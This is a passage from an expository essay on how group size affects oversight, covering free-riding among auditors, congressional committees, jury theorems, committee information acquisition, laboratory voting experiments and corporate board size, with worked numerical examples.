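If each overseer has a chance q of not auditing, the chance that nobody audits is q^n, which equals a quarter of q. A lone overseer would always audit. With two overseers, q is 0.25 and nobody audits about 6% of the time. With three, q is 0.5 and nobody audits 12.5% of the time. As the group grows, q approaches 1 and the chance that nobody audits approaches 25%.

Each overseer's expected gain is three-quarters of b at every group size, so the additional overseers don't benefit from sharing the work. They also duplicate work, since there is a 56% chance that both members of a pair will audit when one audit would be enough.

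A perfect audit is an extreme case because it leaves a second overseer nothing to find. Suppose instead that an audit succeeds half the time, like a check by one of the clerk's supervisors, and costs an eighth of what the answer is worth to each overseer. The table compares the chance that the group fails to learn the answer in the two cases.

| Overseers | Perfect audits, cost one-quarter of benefit | Audits that succeed half the time, cost one-eighth of benefit |
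|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| Very many | 25% | 25% |

When audits are imperfect, adding a second overseer halves the chance of failure, and adding a third halves it again, because every overseer still finds it worthwhile to audit. With four or more, overseers start leaving the work to one another and the group does worse. Three is the best size, even though the overseers spend no time communicating or reaching agreement.

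This loss arises because overseers have to guess what the others are doing, and none of it is a coordination cost. Coordination would reduce it by letting them agree on who audits. Choosing one main committee per chamber, as the 9/11 Commission advised, would be an agreement of this kind.

The game probably overstates how much real overseers wait. Participants in the social loafing experiments cut their effort far less than their incentives implied, and oversight is part of the job for many congressional staff.

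### Regulators who watch more, not less

Free-riding also depends on one overseer's work making another's less valuable, which isn't always the case. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators of one firm. The firm's manager can work to reduce a project's cost or divert money to himself, for example by buying supplies at inflated prices from a company he owns. The regulators can monitor him for diverted money and set targets for the project's cost.

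Regulators who don't fully coordinate monitor more in total than those who do. Monitoring makes diverting money less rewarding, which makes it cheaper to get the manager to work efficiently. Each regulator counts this as an additional benefit of its own monitoring. But the regulators also set easier cost targets, and the manager puts less effort into keeping costs down.

In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's main example, the manager diverts less money under two regulators who choose their monitoring independently than under a single regulator, but he also runs a less efficient firm. Two overseers can therefore watch an agent more closely and still get worse work from it, so counting inspections or hearings is a poor way to judge whether an additional overseer has helped.

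### One lookout or many

Biologists have studied the choice between one diligent watcher and many casual ones in animals that guard against predators. Small birds called yellow-eyed juncos all glance up now and then while they feed, whereas meerkats often post a sentinel on a mound while the others forage. In *Many-Eyes and Sentinels in Selfish and Cooperative Groups*, Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2025) explain both habits with one model.

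Each animal i chooses a level of vigilance, v_i, and all of them benefit from the total, S. An animal's fitness is

b(S) − c(v_i),

where b is the shared benefit of spotting predators and c is the animal's own cost of watching. The benefit flattens as S rises. Measuring vigilance as −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that an animal spots a predator, allows individual levels to be added together. The group's chance of spotting the predator is then 1 − e^(−S), which is the formula for D(n) in another form.

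Sharing the watch among several animals is best when each animal's burden rises faster and faster with its vigilance, but a single sentinel is better when the burden rises more and more slowly. Suppose a group needs a total vigilance of 1. If an animal's burden is the square of its vigilance, one sentinel bears a burden of 1, while four animals sharing the work equally bear a total of 0.25. If the burden is the square root of vigilance, the sentinel's burden is unchanged, but the four animals bear a total of 2.

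Selfish animals tend towards the same arrangements. When each extra bit of vigilance is a greater burden than the last, the most watchful animal finds it hardest to add a little more, so it eases off while others do more. When each extra bit is a smaller burden than the last, an animal that has already climbed a tree can keep watching with little added effort, and the others stop. Pilgrim and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations of 16 animals. They also note that the selfish sentinel arrangement is vulnerable to animals born with a tendency to watch less, which can free-ride on the sentinels and spread through the population.

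Each additional step of congressional oversight could take more effort than the last, or less. Many committees can skim an agency's annual report with little effort, but following its spending closely takes steadily more effort from staff who have other duties. In contrast, much of the work of investigating a complicated program comes at the start, when staff have to learn how it works, and further questions then take little effort. This would favour one specialised committee for programs that are hard to understand and several committees for problems that any attentive outsider can spot.

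The model omits coordination costs, which would make having many watchers less attractive if they had to share their findings. It also treats all units of vigilance as equally good. But a single specialised committee would miss the same kinds of problems every time, which would be a reason to keep a second one even when costs flatten.

### What federal executives reported

The most direct evidence on the number of committees comes from the survey by Clinton and colleagues. They tried to reach every executive who ran or administered a federal program during the Congress of 2007–2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. Of 6,690 people, 2,225 (33%) from 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least some of the questions.

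The executives rated how much influence various groups had over policy decisions in their agency. For each executive, Clinton and colleagues subtracted the rating of congressional committees from the rating of the White House. The result could range from −4 (Congress dominated completely) to +4 (the White House dominated completely). The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six categories that ranged from none to nine or more. The most common answer was three or four.

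Executives who reported more committees thought the White House was stronger relative to Congress. The table shows how much its perceived relative influence rose with each step up in category, such as from one or two committees to three or four. Clinton and colleagues controlled for several other differences, including the executives' political ideology and whether they worked outside Washington.

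| Comparison | Sample | Rise per category | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agencies, all executives | 95 agencies | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Between agencies, career officials only | 95 agencies | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Between individuals | 1,509 people | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Between individuals in the same agency | 1,670 people | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The agency-level figure of 0.22 is nearly a third of a standard deviation. Going from no committees to nine or more would be like going from an agency where the president and Congress both have "a good bit" of influence to one where the president still does but Congress has only "some". Between individuals, the same change corresponds to about half a standard deviation.

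The agency-level effect may be larger because agencies with many committees differ in other ways that Clinton and colleagues didn't measure. Individuals may also be bad at guessing the number of committees, which would make the individual-level figures too small.

The relationship could also run the other way, with committees becoming more active because the White House has gained influence. Clinton and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, each chamber's rules fix committee jurisdictions in the short term, and the researchers found no evidence that this Congress had changed them in response to presidential influence. Second, they tested whether executives who saw signs of growing White House influence, such as an increase in political appointees, reported more committees, and none of these signs had a detectable effect. Executives did report more committees in agencies that were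 important to Bush's agenda, but the main agency-level analysis took that importance into account.

I don't find this check conclusive. The survey question was about active oversight, and a committee can become more active without any change in its jurisdiction. The test also uses the same executives' impressions to measure both the number of committees and the growth of White House influence.

The White House's relative influence rose almost linearly with the number of active committees that executives reported, from none to nine or more. This pattern is another reason for caution, because taken literally it means that Congress has the most relative influence where no committee is active. More likely, some agencies attract attention from both committees and presidents, or an agency that nobody is investigating still takes care not to provoke Congress.

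### Why more committees might mean less influence

Clinton and colleagues tried to find out whether the committees were weaker because they disagreed or because there were so many of them. For 30 agencies, they listed every committee that career executives had named as closely involved. The number of committees ranged from 3 for the National Labor Relations Board to 21 for the Department of Agriculture. They placed the median member of each committee and each agency on the same liberal-to-conservative scale, using voting records for the committee members and the executives' own views for the agencies.

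In 25 of the 30 agencies, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career staff and at least one was more conservative, so some committee would have opposed almost any attempt to move the agency's policy. The number of committees still had a detectable effect on Congress's relative influence, but the spread of their views did not. Clinton and colleagues call this speculative, and with so few agencies, the analysis could easily have missed an effect of disagreement.

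Even if the number of committees matters more than disagreement, the result doesn't identify a coordination cost. The committees may have lost influence because they took time to agree on a response, because each could block the others, or because each left the work to someone else. Clinton and colleagues did find that the majority party hadn't solved the problem, since comparing the White House's influence with that of Democrats in Congress gave almost the same result as comparing it with that of the committees.

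All of these figures rest on executives' perceptions during one Congress, under a president from the opposing party. The pattern might be weaker when one party controls both branches, or in countries where parties have more control over their legislators. The study also measured who influenced an agency, not how many of its faults overseers caught. A large group of committees could be good at finding faults even if it struggled to change what the agency does.

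### Rivals, and the case for overlap

Committees with different aims may do too much oversight, the opposite of the problem in Gailmard's game. In *Decentralized legislative oversight of bureaucratic policy making*, King, Gailmard and Wood (2023) model committees that each try to move an agency's policy towards what they want. Committees with similar aims free-ride and do too little oversight, while those with competing aims do too much because each works to cancel the other's influence and the agency's policy hardly moves. King and colleagues call this excess "dueling oversight" and conclude that restructuring the committees of only one chamber would not easily solve either problem.

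An agency may also exploit having several overseers. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that US intelligence agencies "forum shop", taking a matter to the overseer most likely to give them the result they want. This loss would be separate from those due to overlap, coordination costs, free-riding and correlated errors, because it comes from the agency's behaviour rather than the overseers'.

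Gibson cites a series of intelligence scandals that happened under several overseers, and says the government responded to each by adding more. One example is the CIA's treatment of detainees after the attacks of 2001, when the White House, Congress and the Justice Department all had some responsibility for oversight. But if all the agencies in these cases had several overseers, their scandals can't show whether fewer overseers would have done better.

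The best case for overlapping committees is evidence that hearings work. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 complaints about federal agencies from sources such as inspectors' reports and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem recurred the following year. Problems that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar problems that didn't.

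In one of his examples, Congress ordered the road safety agency in 2000 to build a system for collecting reports of defects, after faulty Firestone tyres had contributed to more than a hundred deaths. The agency delayed. Members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in 2002, and the first part of the system was ready nine months later.

The effect is less certain for particular kinds of problem than it is on average. Among politically prominent problems, the reduction was 14.6%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Committees may also choose problems that an agency was about to fix anyway, which would make hearings look more effective than they are.

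Feinstein argues that when several committees oversee an agency, at least one is more likely to be willing to act on a problem. A committee can hold a hearing, but only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish the agency. A committee whose views differ from those of the full chamber may keep quiet about a problem, because a hearing could prompt Congress to pass a law the committee dislikes. If that committee is the agency's only overseer, nobody investigates the problem.

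Just as an additional overseer may notice a problem that others miss, an additional committee may be willing to investigate a problem that others ignore. This benefit shrinks if the committees tend to stay quiet about the same problems, so overlap helps most when they have different political views. However, in King and colleagues' model, those committees are also the most likely to work against each other.

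Feinstein infers the benefit of overlap from when committees hold hearings and how well those hearings work. His 18.5% figure compares problems with and without a hearing, not agencies with few and many committees. The figure is also compatible with the survey by Clinton and colleagues, because the two may reflect different kinds of oversight. Several committees may be more likely to get a late safety system finished, since one hearing can be enough. They may still be less able to compete with the president over an agency's general direction, since that requires them to act together.

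## Juries and expert committees

A jury, or a panel of experts deciding whether a drug is safe, combines several judgments into one verdict, usually by voting. It can err by passing something bad or rejecting something good. D(n), the formula for the clerk's supervisors, counts only the first kind of mistake, because one report is enough to stop a payment. For overseers who vote, let p be the chance that one member's judgment is right, whichever verdict is correct.

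### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group deciding by majority vote can be right more often than its individual members. His jury theorem assumes that members judge independently and that each is right more than half the time. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

Take members who are each right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same sum for an odd number n is

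M(n) = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k, the number of members who are right, runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

| Members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 7 | 71.0% |
| 9 | 73.3% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Under majority rule, accuracy keeps improving as the group grows, but slowly. The first two extra members add 4.8 percentage points and the next two add 3.5. Three supervisors who each independently catch 60% of errors would together catch 94% if one report were enough to flag an error. Requiring a majority gives up much of that gain in exchange for fewer false alarms.

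Adding one member to an odd-sized panel does not make its verdicts more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. On a panel of three, for example, a fourth vote matters only when the first three split two to one and the new member sides with the minority, creating a tie. The coin toss then corrects a wrong verdict exactly as often as it overturns a right one.

The theorem also works in reverse. If members are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger panels do worse. Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014), in *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, quote Condorcet's warning that a very large assembly is unlikely to consist of very enlightened people and will probably combine ignorance with prejudice.

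When members differ in skill, adding more of them can make a group less accurate, even if each is right more than half the time. If an expert who is right 80% of the time decides by majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 74% of the time. The loss comes entirely from giving weaker judges an equal vote, since the example involves no shirking, time spent in meetings or copied mistakes. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that two new members are sure to help if their average competence exceeds that of every existing member.

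### Members who make the same mistakes

Jurors hear the same witnesses, and experts have often studied the same textbooks, so their errors tend to be correlated. This can reduce the benefit of adding members.

Suppose each member's estimate equals the truth plus an error with variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. The variance of the sum of n errors is then ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

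s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent members would have a variance of s²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of independent members.

With a correlation of r = 0.2, three members are worth 2.1 independent ones, nine are worth 3.5 and 101 are worth 4.8. The formula is equivalent to 1/(r + (1 − r)/n), which is always below 1/r, so a panel with r = 0.2 is worth fewer than five independent members, however large it is. Nine members with r = 0.1 are worth exactly five, so halving the correlation helps a panel of nine more than adding any number of members at r = 0.2. Kohli's nine AI judges, whose votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, would correspond to an r of nearly 0.4.

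The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes. Suppose members are right 60% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.2. They might all rely on the same source and vote identically in one case out of five, and judge independently in the others. A huge panel would then be right in all the independent cases and 60% of the rest, or 92% overall. But the correlation could also arise because cases vary smoothly in difficulty, and some mislead most people. If difficulty follows a beta distribution (a standard bell-like curve), a huge panel is right only about 67% of the time, close to the 68% for five independent members. Someone choosing a panel therefore needs to know why its members agree as well as how often.

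### When a vote is worth preparing for

A juror has to concentrate through days of testimony, and a reviewer has to read the file, whereas Condorcet's model assumes that members get their information without effort. Whether the effort seems worthwhile to a member depends on the chance that her vote will be pivotal, meaning that it will change the verdict.

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) consider a group choosing between two verdicts that are equally likely to be correct. A correct group decision is worth 100 points to every member, and each member can pay 8 points for a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone must vote, and those without a signal can only guess.

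A member of a three-person panel can reason as follows:

1. If the other two agree, her vote changes nothing and neither would her signal.
2. If both of them have paid for signals, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.
3. When they disagree, she decides the outcome. With a signal she is right 70% of the time and without one 50%, so the signal is worth 20 points.
4. The signal is therefore worth 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 points to her on average, which is slightly more than it costs.

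If she and the other members all pay, the panel is right 78.4% of the time. In a panel of seven, her vote matters only if the other six split three to three. The table repeats the calculation for four panel sizes, first assuming that all the other members have paid and then that they are all guessing.

| Members | Value of a signal if the others pay | Value if the others guess | Who pays 8 points | Chance of a correct decision |
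|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Everyone | 70% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 10 | Everyone | 78.4% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | Nobody | 50% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 6.3 | Nobody | 50% |

Adding two members to the best panel, for a total of seven, makes it no more accurate than a coin toss. If all seven paid, they would be right 87% of the time and each would gain 79 points after paying, compared with 50 if nobody paid. But each member would gain even more by not paying while the other six did. This is free-riding, as with Gailmard's congressional committees, and none of the loss is a coordination cost.

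### Inattentive jurors

The collapse is so abrupt partly because uninformed members have to vote, and their guesses outweigh the votes of anyone who did the work. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, responds to American judges who had said that six-person juries are inferior to twelve-person ones. He models a less severe case, in which jurors choose whether to pay attention and those who don't leave the decision to those who do. He finds that jurors in larger panels have less reason to listen, so a larger jury can be less accurate.

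Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in their note on Mukhopadhaya's article, work through an example in which an attentive juror is right 75% of the time and the burden of being attentive equals a tenth of the value she places on a correct verdict. Inattentive jurors abstain, and a coin toss settles ties. In the symmetric equilibrium, as in the volunteer's dilemma, every juror is attentive with the same probability. Solving their equations for four jury sizes gives these results.

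| Jurors | Chance that each pays attention | Average number paying attention | Chance that nobody does | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 1.3 | 19% | 71% |
| 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 29% | 69% |

Each juror after the first lowers accuracy, but only slightly. Going from six jurors to twelve lowers it by less than one percentage point, because attention per juror falls roughly in proportion to the size of the jury. Accuracy instead peaks at three jurors under Mukhopadhaya's assumption that a wholly inattentive jury is worth nothing, rather than as much as a coin toss.

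Bag and colleagues object to the assumption that all jurors behave alike. Some might never pay attention while the others do, and no juror would then gain by changing her behaviour. A jury of twelve could then be as accurate as the best smaller jury, because the extra members would be idle. The objection holds only if jurors somehow settle who will pay attention. Even then, including idle jurors is wasteful if summoning them costs anything.

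The voting rule also affects how much members learn. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, finds that members gather too little information because everyone shares the benefit, and that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if their information is accurate enough. If seven members must all agree to overturn a decision, one member's vote matters only when the other six vote to overturn. When overturning is right and every member has gathered information, this happens 74% of the time if the information is 95% accurate but only 12% of the time if it is 70% accurate, so a unanimity rule gives members with poor information little reason to prepare.

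According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, Persico's argument implies that there is a best committee size for any given voting rule and signal accuracy. *Information Acquisition in Committees* finds that this size can rise or fall as signals become more accurate.

An organisation might try to solve the problem by paying members for correct decisions. *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) models members who have no other reason to care about the outcome. In the model, the cheapest rewards that make members gather information also lead them to decide by majority, whatever the committee's size.

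### A price on every evaluation

Panels can also be too large even when every member works hard. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee that accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. Every member evaluates every project, so no one free-rides, but each evaluation costs money.

Suppose half of all projects are good. Accepting a good one gains 100 and accepting a bad one loses 100. Each member approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Simple majority is then the best rule. Before the cost of evaluation, expected profit per project is 20 with one member, 28.4 with three, 33.7 with five and 37.4 with seven. If each member's evaluation costs 2, profit peaks at 23.7 with five members. If it costs 1, the best size is eleven.

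The approval threshold can matter as much as the committee's size. If only a quarter of projects are good, the same five members lose 1.3 per project under majority rule, after paying 2 for each evaluation, but make 0.9 if they require four approvals.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best approval threshold rises as projects get worse. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. When evaluations become more expensive, the best committee shrinks and its threshold falls, but by less than the number of members removed.

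Their model also quantifies the downside of letting any single overseer stop something, as the clerk's supervisors can. This amounts to requiring unanimous approval. Three members with the error rates above would approve under 3% of bad projects, but they would also block 66% of good ones. If they evaluated each project in turn and stopped at the first rejection, they would reach the same decisions more slowly but with fewer evaluations, averaging 1.4 for a bad project and 2.2 for a good one instead of three.

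These evaluation costs, like Nielsen and Landauer's fee for each evaluator, are not coordination costs. Sah and Stiglitz mention coordination only in a footnote and leave it out of their model. The footnote describes two cases, in which the time members spend reporting grows in proportion to the number of members or to the number of pairs of members.

### How much an oversized committee loses

In *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Koriyama and Szentes (2009) find that making a committee too large does surprisingly little harm, which matters if the best size is hard to calculate. In their model, members share a goal and decide separately whether to pay for a signal. They then pool what they have learned and make the best decision the evidence allows, and a member without a signal adds no noise.

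Up to a certain size, every member does the work, and each extra member improves the result. The best size, n*, is either that size or one more. Beyond n*, members start to leave the work to each other. Even in its worst equilibrium, though, any larger committee still does better than one with n* − 2 members. In one example with 100 people, the best size is twelve, so a committee of all 100 would do better than a committee of ten.

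The loss is small for the same reason as in the jury example. As the group grows, each member becomes less likely to gather information, but the group as a whole keeps gathering it up to roughly the point where one more signal is barely worth gathering for an individual member.

Koriyama and Szentes conclude that an organisation unsure about its members' information may do best to make the committee as large as possible. The advice for a company unsure which coordination penalty its supervisors face is the opposite, because Koriyama and Szentes assume that discussion takes no time or effort. Their result puts a limit on the damage from free-riding but doesn't account for the burden of meetings.

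The bound also requires that each extra signal adds less value than the one before, and that the ratio of each signal's added value to the previous one's rises as signals accumulate. These conditions hold when signals vary in strength along a bell curve and the two verdicts start out equally attractive. They fail when every signal is a yes or no of equal strength, because the second, fourth and sixth signals then add nothing. The examples in which a panel of seven collapses and a jury of twelve is worse than one juror both use yes-or-no signals, so the bound does not apply to them.

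Researchers also disagree about whether acquiring information has a minimum cost. Koriyama and Szentes discuss a 2006 model by César Martinelli in which members can acquire very small amounts of information at almost no cost. In that model, a huge electorate is almost certain to decide correctly, even though each voter learns very little. Koriyama and Szentes reply that a juror has to sit through the trial even if she ignores it, and that a fixed cost like this prevents accuracy from approaching 100%.

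### Paying for a signal in the laboratory

Three groups of economists have tested these predictions in similar experiments with students. A computer secretly picks one of two equally likely colours, each group member can pay for a clue, and everyone in the group earns money if the group votes for the right colour. Members cannot talk to each other, and the experimenters reshuffle the groups after every round.

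Bhattacharya and colleagues had 368 students in Pittsburgh each play 25 rounds, in which they had to vote whether or not they had paid for a clue. Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, compared compulsory with voluntary voting among 220 students in Cologne. Elbittar and colleagues let students in Mexico City abstain and randomly varied the price of a clue. They also compared majority rule with a rule under which a default colour won unless every vote cast was for the other colour.

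| Experiment | Accuracy of one clue | Paid, groups of 3 | Paid, groups of 7 | Correct, groups of 3 | Correct, groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, clue costs 5 points | 70% | 70% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Pittsburgh, clue costs 8 points | 70% | 58% | 51% | 65% | 71% |
| Pittsburgh, clue costs 8 points | 100% | 82% | 56% | 99% | 95% |
| Cologne, compulsory voting | 75% | 47% | 38% | 69% | 69% |
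| Cologne, voluntary voting | 75% | 35% | 27% | 62% | 66% |
| Mexico City, majority | 67% | 33% | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Mexico City, unanimity | 67% | 27% | 27% | 56% | 56% |

With imperfect clues, many members of larger groups still paid for information. The second row of the table shows the numerical case described earlier, in which theory predicts that everyone in a group of three pays and nobody in a group of seven does. Slightly more than half actually paid at both sizes. In groups of thirteen, where theory again predicts that nobody pays, 46% did, and the groups were right 76% of the time. After subtracting what they spent on clues, members of groups of thirteen earned about 72 points a round, compared with about 60 in groups of three.

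Returns turned negative only when clues were perfect. With perfect clues, the share of students who paid fell from 82% to 56% and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, both close to the predictions, though the fall in accuracy was only marginally significant. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride may be easier to see when a single clue reveals the answer. They attribute the excess buying of imperfect clues to a mixture of ordinary mistakes and a dislike of risk.

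In every experiment with imperfect clues, groups of three were right less often than one person would have been after buying a clue and deciding alone. Groups of seven did better than the lone person would have only in Pittsburgh.

Many members voted without any information. In Cologne, about 40% of uninformed students voted even when they could abstain, and under majority rule in Mexico City more than 60% did. Suppose one member of a group of three has a clue that is right 75% of the time. The group is also right 75% of the time if the other two abstain, but only 62.5% if they guess. Elbittar and colleagues think many students trusted their hunches, and estimate that about 40% were of this type in three of their four treatments.

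In Großer and Seebauer's experiment in Cologne, students bought more clues when they could not abstain, and groups of three were right more often. Forcing everyone to vote did not make group decisions worse. Großer and Seebauer suggest that members have more reason to inform themselves when they know others will have to guess.

These experiments measure free-riding and uninformed voting without any coordination cost, because the students could not deliberate. Real committees do deliberate, and many keep the same members for years. *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition* (Seebauer and Großer, 2017) reports that committees with fixed membership did even worse than committees formed afresh each time, and that their performance varied more, although fixed membership might be expected to discourage shirking. Seebauer and Großer attribute this to members learning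 little about how much effort their colleagues had made.

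## Corporate boards

A company's board oversees its managers on behalf of the shareholders. The directors hire the chief executive (CEO), set her pay, advise her and can dismiss her. Some directors, known as insiders, are the company's own executives, while outside directors have their main jobs elsewhere. Economists have compared boards of different sizes since the 1990s. Their main difficulty has been that companies choose the size of their own boards.

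### The case against large boards

*The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993) uses General Motors as its main example of failed oversight. Between 1980 and 1990, the company spent $67.2 billion on research and on investment beyond what it needed to replace worn-out equipment. At the end of that period, its shares were worth a total of $26.2 billion. Jensen thought that few boards did their job well without an outside crisis, partly because directors valued politeness over frankness. He argued that boards with more than seven or eight members work less well and are easier for the CEO to control.

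Lipton and Lorsch (1992), in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, put more weight on lack of time. The typical board met fewer than eight times a year, its members rarely spent a full working day together, and management's reports took up much of the meeting. Lipton and Lorsch wrote that everyone has a harder time expressing an opinion when a board has more than ten directors. In three hours of discussion, ten directors would get 18 minutes each, and fifteen would get 12.

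Limited speaking time is a coordination cost that can make an extra director useless without making the board worse. An extra director does harm if crowding leads others to keep their doubts to themselves, which Lipton and Lorsch thought boardroom customs already encouraged. Directors on a large board may also free-ride because, like jurors on a large jury, each has less influence and so less reason to prepare.

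### The first measurements

In *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, Yermack (1996) compared 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. He measured their success by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Companies with larger boards had a lower Q, even after he controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider ownership.

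The pattern of declining company value doesn't fit the warnings about large boards very well. Most boards in Yermack's sample had between six and 24 members. *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) reports that his data show the greatest loss of value between five and ten members and almost no change between ten and 18. He found no consistent relationship below six, where he had few companies. In an earlier version with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994), value declines from four directors to ten and then levels off. If crowded discussions were the main problem, most of the loss should come above ten. If coordination problems grew with the number of pairs of directors, the decline would also get steeper as boards grew.

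Studies in several other countries have also linked larger boards to weaker company performance. *Size Really Matters* (Mak and Kusnadi, 2005) found this in Singapore and Malaysia, also using Tobin's Q. But other studies found no clear relationship in the Netherlands or South Korea, and a positive one in Australia and among US banks. The result may also depend on how performance is measured. Eisenberg and colleagues report that Bhagat and Black reproduced Yermack's result with his measure but not with others.

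Eisenberg and colleagues studied 879 small and medium-sized Finnish companies, whose boards had a median of three members. Most had no publicly traded shares, so the researchers measured performance by return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns), compared with the industry median. This measure fell as board size increased from two to six members. Too few companies had larger boards to conclude much about them.

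Problems with CEO control are a less likely explanation in companies this small, because the owners often run the business themselves. Three or four directors should also have little trouble communicating. Yet by one calculation from the Finnish estimates, going from three directors to four would cut a 13% return on assets by about 11 percentage points. One more director seems unlikely to cause so large a drop.

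### Why there could be a best number

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, model a board on which every outside director brings expertise but gives the others a reason to work less. The company must choose its size, and the most profitable size depends on one fact that insiders know from their daily work and another that outside directors can learn only by studying how their general knowledge applies to the company. Insiders want the company to be larger than is best for shareholders, so they don't tell the outside directors everything they know.

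Each of n outside directors chooses an effort e, which is also her chance of learning the missing fact. The directors share what they learn, so the board learns the fact if at least one of them does. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is D(n) with chosen effort in place of a fixed detection probability.

Let V be the value of the fact to the company, α the share of the company that each outside director owns, and c(e) the burden of her effort. Working slightly harder benefits her only if none of the other n − 1 directors learns the fact. She therefore stops where

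c′(e) = (1 − e)^(n − 1) × αV.

Each director weighs the burden of a little more effort against what she can expect to gain from it. Adding a director lowers that expected gain for everyone on the board, so they all do less.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − e and rearranging gives the chance that nobody learns the fact:

(1 − e)^n = c′(e)(1 − e) / αV.

If each director's stake is fixed, the best board size is the one at which members work just hard enough to minimize c′(e)(1 − e). This quantity is the burden of a little more vigilance, measured as it was for the juncos and meerkats. If it always falls as a director does more, a single director should do all the work, like a sentinel. If it always rises, more directors are always better. Harris and Raviv assume that it falls at first and then rises, so the best number is somewhere in between.

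Suppose the fact is worth 100 to each director (αV = 100) and c′(e)(1 − e) equals 35 − 30e + 60e², which is smallest at e = 0.25. This follows the form of an example in their article, with numbers chosen for illustration, and gives the following results.

| Outside directors | Chance that each learns the fact | Chance that the board learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 42% | 66.9% |
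| 3 | 32% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 21% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 13% | 67.9% |
| 16 | 7% | 66.7% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 65.0% |

A board of four directors does best, but a board of sixteen does almost as well. If two directors each worked as hard as a lone director, they would learn the fact 85% of the time. Free-riding removes most of the benefit of extra directors but does little harm beyond that, much as in Koriyama and Szentes's model of oversized committees.

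The decline in the table levels off, as it did in Yermack's results, so free-riding fits the shape of his results better than a pairwise coordination cost does. With these numbers, though, the decline is far too small to explain a large loss of value. The model also leaves out directors' pay, which Harris and Raviv treat as negligible for a large company, and any time lost in discussion.

### Companies choose their boards

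Companies with larger boards may have worse results even if every director is worth having. Suppose two companies each have a clerk who makes one wrong payment a month. Each supervisor costs 10 a month and independently catches the error half the time. A missed error costs the first company 50 and the second 400. The first company does best with two supervisors and the second with five, but the second still has higher expected monthly costs from supervision and missed errors, at 62.5 compared with 32.5.

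The first company should hire two supervisors, because they save it 25 and 12.5, while a third would save only 6.25. The second should hire five. Uncaught errors then cost each company an average of 12.5 a month. Including salaries, the total cost is 32.5 a month for the first company and 62.5 for the second.

The second company has more supervisors because it has more to lose. A researcher who compared the two companies would find that the second did worse, even though its losses would rise to 65 if it dismissed its fifth supervisor. The comparison therefore cannot measure the effect of an additional supervisor.

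The same problem affects boards. In Harris and Raviv's model, profits and the number of outside directors both depend on the importance of each side's information and the value of outside directors' time. Changes in these factors can produce a negative correlation between profits and the number of outside directors even when no board is too large. Harris and Raviv describe a similar result from a model by Charu Raheja, in which coordination problems make it harder for a larger group of outsiders to gather information. In that model, companies whose managers are harder to control may have larger boards and lower profits. Low profits could also lead companies to add directors. Eisenberg and colleagues checked for this in Finland and found no significant link between past returns and changes in board size.

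Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2008), in *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards*, asked whether companies choose their boards sensibly. They followed 82 US companies that survived from 1935 to 2000, because companies that lasted that long had probably found boards that suited them. They expected each company to weigh the information directors bring against coordination costs and free-riding.

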